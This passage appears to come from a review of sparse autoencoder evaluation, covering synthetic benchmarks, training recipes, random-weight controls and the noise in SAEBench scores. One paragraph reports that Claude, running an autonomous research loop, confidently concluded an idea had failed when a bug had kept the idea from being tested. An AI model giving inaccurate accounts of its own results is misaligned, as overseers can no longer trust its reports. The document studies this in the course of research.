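Earlier synthetic tests were mostly small, and each research group built its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 as a larger, standard test. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The most common features appear in up to 40 percent of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05 percent. An average input contains 34 features.

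About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each parent has up to four children, which appear only when the parent does and never together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be children of "animal", since no animal is both. A stronger parent also makes its child stronger. Weak random correlations link features beyond the trees. The data therefore contain the conditions that produce absorption and hedging, but every feature is a single direction.

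The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features in the data, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Each test SAE takes about 20 minutes to train on a single GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each setting.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, and no setting avoided both errors. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 score of 0.97.

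A probe compares one weighted sum of the activation with a threshold, and a JumpReLU latent fires by the same rule. The probes' result therefore shows that an ordinary encoder could fire almost perfectly on these data if training gave it the right weights. The amortisation gap still affects how accurately such an encoder estimates feature strengths, but it does not explain why the best SAE scored 0.88 instead of 0.97.

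Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are directions. The experiment shows that SAEs can fail even when no features are curved, but it cannot rule out that curved features cause further failures in language models.

### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

Matching pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before picking the next. They reconstructed the data best but had poor F1 and MCC scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into spaces of 256 to 1,536 dimensions. Features overlap more in fewer dimensions, which made reconstruction worse for the other kinds of SAE. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better as overlap grew, but their F1 and MCC scores fell.

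A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose matching pursuit has subtracted every feature that has a latent, leaving one feature that has none. The next step picks the latent that best fits the remainder. Among 4,096 random directions, the best fit has a cosine similarity with the remaining feature of about 0.09 in 1,536 dimensions and about 0.23 in 256. Using that latent removes under 1 percent of the remaining squared error in the larger space and about 5 percent in the smaller one. Reconstruction improves, but the latent has fired when its own feature is absent.

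Vafaii and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a higher L0 and slightly different data. At the standard level of overlap, in 768 dimensions, matching pursuit's MCC of 0.71 was slightly lower than BatchTopK's 0.73 and Matryoshka's 0.76. At the highest level, in 256 dimensions, matching pursuit's MCC was clearly higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.51 for Matryoshka. Its weakness on the original test therefore depends at least partly on the settings.

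### An automated search for better training

Because the test is quick and gives a clear score, a language model can try to improve SAEs on it with little supervision. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, in a loop. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, implemented it, trained SAEs and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited a file of instructions and suggestions.

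Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day it reached 0.97, the same as the supervised probes, and the MCC had risen from 0.78 to 0.84. The final SAE combined five changes, four of which affect only training:

- **A falling K.** Training starts with more active latents than the target and lowers the number steadily. This fits the earlier finding that it is better for L0 to start too high than too low. The option already existed in Chanin's code, and the Llama Scope project had used it before.
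- **Detached inner groups.** With Matryoshka groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, the first 128 latents normally learn from the reconstruction errors of all four groups. In the new version they learn only from their own group's error and that of the full dictionary. Chanin had suggested this one.
- **Sorting by frequency.** The Matryoshka loss normally uses a fixed order of latents, so a latent late in the order that happens to learn a common feature has to unlearn it. The new version re-sorts the latents by how often they fire before computing the loss. Revived dead latents automatically start in the outermost group.
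- **A reweighted loss.** This gives more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly.

The reweighted loss, called TERM, replaces the average of the individual losses Lᵢ over a batch of N inputs with

(1/t) · log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ))

Claude set t to about 0.002, so an input whose loss is 100 higher than another's counts about 1.22 times as much. This is a mild adjustment, since the activations have an average squared length of around 800. Claude found the loss function in a paper on SAEs for rare concepts, which had not proposed it as a general improvement. The loss function helped only slightly.

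### The one change to the encoder

Claude took the fifth change from a 2010 paper on sparse coding by Gregor and LeCun, which it found without prompting. Their method, LISTA, trains a network to approximate a slow iterative algorithm in a few steps. In Claude's version, the encoder first estimates the latents and reconstructs the input from that estimate. It then passes the remaining error through the same encoder matrix and adds 0.3 times the result to the estimate.

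The earlier example of two overlapping directions, d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8), shows why this helps. Suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, and each encoder row equals its decoder direction. The first estimate is 0.6 for latent 1 and 1 for latent 2, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 0.8) and the error is (−0.6, 0). Applying the encoder to this error gives −0.6 for latent 1 and −0.36 for latent 2. After the correction, the latents are 0.42 and 0.89. The false activation of latent 1 has fallen by 30 percent and the true activation of latent 2 by only 11 percent, so the selection step can separate them more easily.

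One correction worked best. More than three corrections, or separate weights for each, made the SAE reconstruct better but follow the true features less well. So a more powerful encoder overfitted here, as matching pursuit seemed to.

Another researcher had set Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier, and they found a different encoder change, which reached an F1 score of 0.989. After ordinary encoding, it checks how much each active latent contributes once the others have explained what they can. The score for a latent with value z and decoder direction d is

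(x − x̂) · d + z‖d‖²

and the method switches off latents whose score is below a threshold. In the example, latent 1 scores −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 and latent 2 scores −0.36 + 1 = 0.64, so a threshold between the two removes the false reading completely. The result is above the probes' 0.97, which is possible because the decision about one latent now depends on the others.

Chanin credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points of improvement. The F1 score rose by nine points in total, so changes to training probably account for a good part of the rise. The search does not show whether changes to training alone could have reached 0.97.

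### Why MCC stopped at 0.84

Chanin estimated the highest MCC possible at this width by training a decoder to reconstruct the activations from the true strengths of 4,096 features on every input, which made the encoding perfect. The decoder's MCC was about 0.87. By this estimate, the search had achieved two thirds of the possible improvement.

The remaining 0.13 is consistent with hedging, since the other 12,288 features have no latents. This limit comes from the loss, not the form of the SAE, because a decoder made of the true directions would score exactly 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses such a decoder as its perfect reference. Chanin thinks getting above 0.87 would take a new kind of reconstruction loss, which would be a change to training alone.

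### Fitting one benchmark

Claude tried many ideas against a single synthetic model and kept those that raised the score, so some of the gains may come from luck or peculiarities of that model. A commenter on Chanin's post raised this objection, noting that an automated search can test far more ideas than a person can. Chanin agreed that much of the improvement might be noise of this kind and planned to repeat the search on a set of varied models.

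Claude's own reports were not a reliable check against mistakes. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed. It also tended to keep building on its first successes unless Chanin pushed it to try something different.

In the first tests on language models, the LISTA encoder seemed to break when the correction had a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He thought sorting by frequency was almost certainly an improvement but had not shown it. Testing a single change properly could cost over $1,000, because scores vary so much between runs that each comparison needs several seeds and several L0 values.

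### One latent for every feature

The standard test uses SAEs with too few latents to represent most of the features, however well they train, so it cannot distinguish failures of training from the effects of limited size. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues separated the two by training SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. They tested the usual training recipes and improved ones from a public collection of full-width SAEs.

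The improved recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training and use a different target L0. They also prevent dead latents. In JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs they do this by resampling, and in BatchTopK SAEs by reserving a place for each latent's strongest activation in every batch during the first 90 percent of training. The finished SAEs have their ordinary form, so these are all changes to training alone. In the table, rare features are the least common quarter.

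| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, usual recipe | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved recipe | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, usual recipe | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved recipe | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, usual recipe | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved recipe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
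| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | under 1 |

Results differ far more between training recipes than between kinds of SAE. With the usual recipes, half of the JumpReLU latents died, and even the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty did better than all three newer kinds, with an MCC of 0.65. Better training closed about nine tenths of JumpReLU's gap to BeFOND in MCC and about four fifths in F1. Those shares somewhat overstate the benefit of better training because they start from a poorly trained SAE. Each improved recipe was also run only once.

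BeFOND, which combines iterative inference with a natural-gradient learning rule, still did best, especially at detecting when features were present. As on Gemma 2 2B, iterative inference with a standard optimiser did worse. Its MCC of 0.78 and F1 score of 0.85 were no better than those of the improved JumpReLU SAE.

In another experiment, Vafaii and colleagues varied the geometry of both inference and learning, with separately tuned settings. The version that used natural gradients for both reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates, while the versions that used an ordinary gradient for learning did not reach that score in 100,000 updates.

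Inference mattered more when features were crowded. With 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions, letting overlapping latents suppress one another raised BeFOND's MCC from 0.28 to 0.69. However, BeFOND currently takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

Matching pursuit also did much better here than on the standard test, and it performed far better than the three newer designs trained with their usual recipes. This fits the explanation that matching pursuit fails by using existing latents to imitate missing features, because a full-width dictionary has room for every feature.

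### A test that most SAEs failed

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a much worse result on simpler data. Their data had 3,200 independent features with no hierarchy, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. An average input contained about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them.

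In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common, while TopK recovered 43 percent. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

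Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because its limit applies to every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's limit on the average. If so, TopK's success is partly a matter of training, because a researcher could train a dictionary with TopK and then fit a different encoder to it without losing the recovered directions.

They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simple setup, since on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as trained TopK SAEs. This evidence is inconclusive, because scores that barely differ between trained and partly random SAEs cannot show whether TopK recovers more features than other SAE types. But in Choi and colleagues' tests on other synthetic data, with 9,216 features, a ReLU SAE matched the true dictionary far better than a TopK SAE did.

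### Why Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and last in another

Much of the disagreement comes from the data. The Matryoshka loss is designed for general features that accompany specific ones, and Korznikov and colleagues' main data have no such pairs. When all features are also equally common, no feature fits the smallest group better than any other. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have no nested groups, failed in the same way, so nesting cannot be the main reason for the failure.

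Features also interfere with each other more in Korznikov and colleagues' data than in SynthSAEBench. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. If all features have strength 1, the other features present on an input shift the reading for one feature by about 0.44 in Korznikov and colleagues' data and about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In the realistic version of their data, about half of the features are also rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench.

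The studies also measure success differently. The MCC on the standard SynthSAEBench test covers 4,096 pairs, so an SAE can score well by learning the common features and missing the other three quarters of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues check every true feature, so their results show when an SAE misses many rare ones.

None of this explains their second experiment, in which they ran the same four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench itself. They measured the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent:

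| SAE | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka again came last, on data with a hierarchy. TopK came first, which does not contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results because they did not test it, but the order of the other three methods does contradict them. Dictionary width is one likely reason for the disagreement. A dictionary with 4,096 latents could hardly average 0.825 over 16,384 features, so these dictionaries were probably much wider than those in the standard test.

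Training details also affect the rankings. At full width, the change of training recipe raised the Matryoshka SAE's MCC from 0.58 to 0.84, more than enough to reverse most rankings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs lose many latents at low L0, and they added an auxiliary loss for each group to reduce this. Korznikov and colleagues reused their earlier training settings and tried only two L0 values, one well below the average of 34 features present and one well above it. Their ranking is therefore better evidence about particular training recipes than about what each kind of SAE can learn.

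### Data built to suit SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present SynthSAEBench as a complement to tests on language models. They argue that if an SAE cannot recover sparse linear features under controlled conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work on a real model. On this view, a method that passes the benchmark still needs to be tested on language models.

The argument is reasonable, but a method could fail on the benchmark and still work on a trained network. The benchmark places its features in nearly random directions, whereas training can arrange a network's features to suit the data, for example by giving features that often occur together directions that interfere less, which could help the method. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchy goes, so a failure under one choice of these settings may not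 carry over to another.

When a new training recipe raises MCC from 0.48 to 0.86 without changing the SAE's architecture, the form of the encoder or decoder cannot have caused the earlier failure. This conclusion holds for data in which every feature is a direction, but it may not extend to planes, curves or dense components, which the benchmark leaves out.

The size of an improvement on synthetic data is a poor guide to its value on a language model. BeFOND's F1 score on rare synthetic features was more than twice that of any of the three newer SAE designs trained with their usual recipes, but on Gemma 2 2B its advantage in classifying with a single latent was 1.5 percentage points.

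## Whether the benchmarks can detect a repair

Unlike in synthetic data, the true features in a language model are unknown, so researchers judge most claimed repairs by indirect scores, often those in *SAEBench*. Two 2026 studies cast doubt on these scores. One found that SAEs with partly random weights do well on several of them, and the other found that many of the scores are too noisy or insensitive to detect small improvements.

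### What SAEBench measures

The suite has eight main tests:

- **Loss recovered** measures how well the language model still predicts text when SAE reconstructions replace its activations.
- **Automated interpretability** checks whether a written description of a latent lets a language model predict which texts activate it.
- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier for a known concept, such as the language of a text, on only one, two or five latents.
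- **Absorption** looks for gaps in latents that detect a word's first letter.
- **RAVEL** edits latents to change one fact and leave related facts alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still associate it with French.
- **Unlearning** suppresses latents linked to biology and checks whether the model gets worse at hazardous biology questions but not at other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when guessing professions, and measures how much removing the latents linked to that cue corrects it.
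- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

The benchmark's designers advise against combining the results into one score, because users have different priorities and the tests differ in scale and noise. They acknowledge that some scores are noisy, but think SCR and absorption show clear differences between kinds of SAE.

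### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three controls on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. In the first control, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called soft-frozen, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder directions stayed random. If a high benchmark score shows that an SAE has learned real features, trained SAEs should clearly beat all three controls.

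In the headline results, the controls came close. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL. However, these figures do not all come from the same control, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
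|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on one-latent probing but is much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE at editing but is worse at probing. With five latents, even the best control in each comparison scored 3.0 to 7.9 percent below the trained SAE.

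The controls were also partly trained. Shi and colleagues point out that training still updated the thresholds, offsets and whichever matrix was not frozen. Both decoder controls therefore had a fully trained encoder. For the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution matching the covariance of real activations, so even those directions contained some information about the model.

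The soft-frozen decoder had considerable freedom. If r is a latent's starting direction and w is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

0.8r + 0.6w

A decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues are right that an SAE limited in this way has almost no chance of matching a given feature closely, but it can still learn a good deal about that feature. By the same calculation, a stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only 0.31 with the feature. The causal editing score fell only to 0.681 under that limit, so the test seems fairly insensitive to the exact decoder directions.

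Shi and colleagues add that causal editing is informative only at this layer, because trained SAEs and controls all scored close to 0.5 at the other two sites. Across all three sites, trained SAEs significantly outperformed a control in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Near-parity" therefore fairly describes the best control on each test, but not the controls in general.

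An earlier test on a circuit, the parts of a model that together perform one task, separated trained and frozen SAEs more clearly. Makelov and colleagues used the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. They changed a few latents to make an activation resemble one from a different sentence, such as one with the names in the opposite order, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it did when they swapped in the other activation itself. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences but with their decoders frozen.

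However, the frozen SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on general text, the usual training data. The test can therefore detect learned directions, but it gives little reassurance about ordinary SAEs.

### How far apart two scores must be

In May 2026, Chanin published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six evaluations from the suite. He first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any spread in the scores was noise from the evaluation.

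From this spread he calculated a minimum reliable difference, the gap that two SAEs need before a single score for each is good evidence that one is better. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2·s. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, the multiplier for 95 percent confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The threshold is therefore

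2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

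The first row uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, which SAEBench added after its original publication.

On the five-dataset version of one-latent probing, the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.692. The gap of 0.029 is below the threshold of 0.035, so one score for each is not enough to conclude that training the decoder helped. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds and also found no significant difference. On the 113-dataset version, a gap of the same size would be about seven times that version's threshold.

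Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three runs per SAE and 1.5s with five, although he states 1.6s and 1.0s. The values in the table are only a guide for other SAEs, since the noise varied by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs he tested.

These thresholds show only whether two particular SAEs differ. Comparing training methods also requires several training runs of each, because the same method can produce a good SAE from one starting point and a worse one from another. Repeating the evaluation on a single SAE does not reveal this variation.

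### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A benchmark score can be precise without measuring whether an SAE has found the true directions. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for the synthetic data in SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known, and compared each score with how well the SAE had recovered them. He tested 35 trained SAEs, five kinds at seven values of L0 each.

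Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with recovery was between 0.49 and 0.87 on concepts that depended at least partly on features the SAE had room for. But it could not distinguish between good SAEs. On single features, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

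At the standard setting, which removes 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery and SCR had a correlation of 0.65. When SCR removed 500 latents, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE, with true directions and exact feature strengths, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is possibly because the test removes 10 latents from every SAE. Only one or two latents in a perfect SAE represent the misleading cue, so removing the rest may destroy useful information.

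Both scores also fell as training went on. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of Gemma activations and tested them at 28 checkpoints. TPP declined in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, and SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting. Together with the synthetic results, these declines support Chanin's advice to stop using SCR and TPP to compare SAEs. They do not prove that the tests are wrong, because some defects, such as absorption, can get worse with longer training.

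In another check, he shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote the wrong direction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, but scores on both versions of sparse probing and automated interpretability barely changed, because they depend only on when and how strongly latents fire. A repair that corrected only the decoder, for example by removing a child feature's direction from its parent's latent, would therefore not show up in probing or automated interpretability.

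### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most proposed repairs change one detail of training, so the SAEs being compared are similar. To imitate such a comparison, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many group sizes the loss sampled at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds and separated the variation in every score into variation between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run.

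Only 7 of 34 metric settings showed a difference between variants clearly larger than chance would produce. Three of the seven measure reconstruction, and one counts live latents. The other three are the combined RAVEL score and two settings of sparse probing on 113 datasets, one using a single latent and the other using five. In the five-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 5 percent of the variation and the training seed for 71 percent.

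The four variants may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect test would not separate them. Tests on real activations cannot rule this out. The scores do become less consistent with each other as SAEs become more similar. The average rank correlation between different scores was 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the longer training runs, but 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants, so which variant looked best depended mostly on the score.

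### False gains and missed gains

Suppose that a new method really raises one-latent accuracy by one percentage point, and a researcher runs the five-dataset version once on each SAE. With the noise Chanin measured, the better SAE would score lower in about one comparison in five. Its lead would exceed the minimum reliable difference in only about one in forty. Even if small improvements like this could add up to a much better SAE, researchers might discard most of them.

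The same noise produces false gains. If a researcher tries ten equally good variants and reports the best, its score will on average be about 1.4 points above their true level. Differences between training seeds make both problems worse.

This doubt applies to several results described earlier, including the smaller gains from masking words during training. In the work on feature hedging, TPP and SCR scores were best at different weights for the Matryoshka loss. Since neither test tracks quality reliably, the difference may have little to do with the SAEs.

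The evidence that the Matryoshka loss reduces absorption is much stronger, even though Chanin did not audit the absorption metric. Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each kind, so the spread between their runs includes both evaluation noise and differences between seeds. The difference in absorption between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs was far larger than that spread.

### What a convincing test would take

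No single score is enough to detect a repair. Reconstruction error is the most precise, but an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features, and one dominant direction can inflate explained variance. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable of the other measures, but it does not test the decoder. The combined RAVEL score depends on the decoder, but the soft-frozen control matched trained SAEs on it, and SAEBench's version works only for Gemma 2 2B. Using these scores together would compensate for some of these weaknesses.

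Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, and reporting the gap on each test separately. *SAEBench* recommends comparing methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores change with L0 and a method could otherwise seem better only because its SAE was less sparse. Each method also needs several training seeds at each L0 value. If a repair targets one defect, the comparison should also measure that defect directly.

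All this takes a lot of compute. Chanin's SAEs with 32,768 latents each took about 3 hours to train on an H100 GPU for 300 million tokens, and about 12 hours for 1.5 billion. Testing a new method, a baseline and three controls, each with five seeds at three L0 values, would need 75 training runs. That is about 225 hours for the shorter runs or 900 for the longer ones, not counting evaluation. Training on SynthSAEBench takes far less compute, so researchers can use it to screen ideas first.
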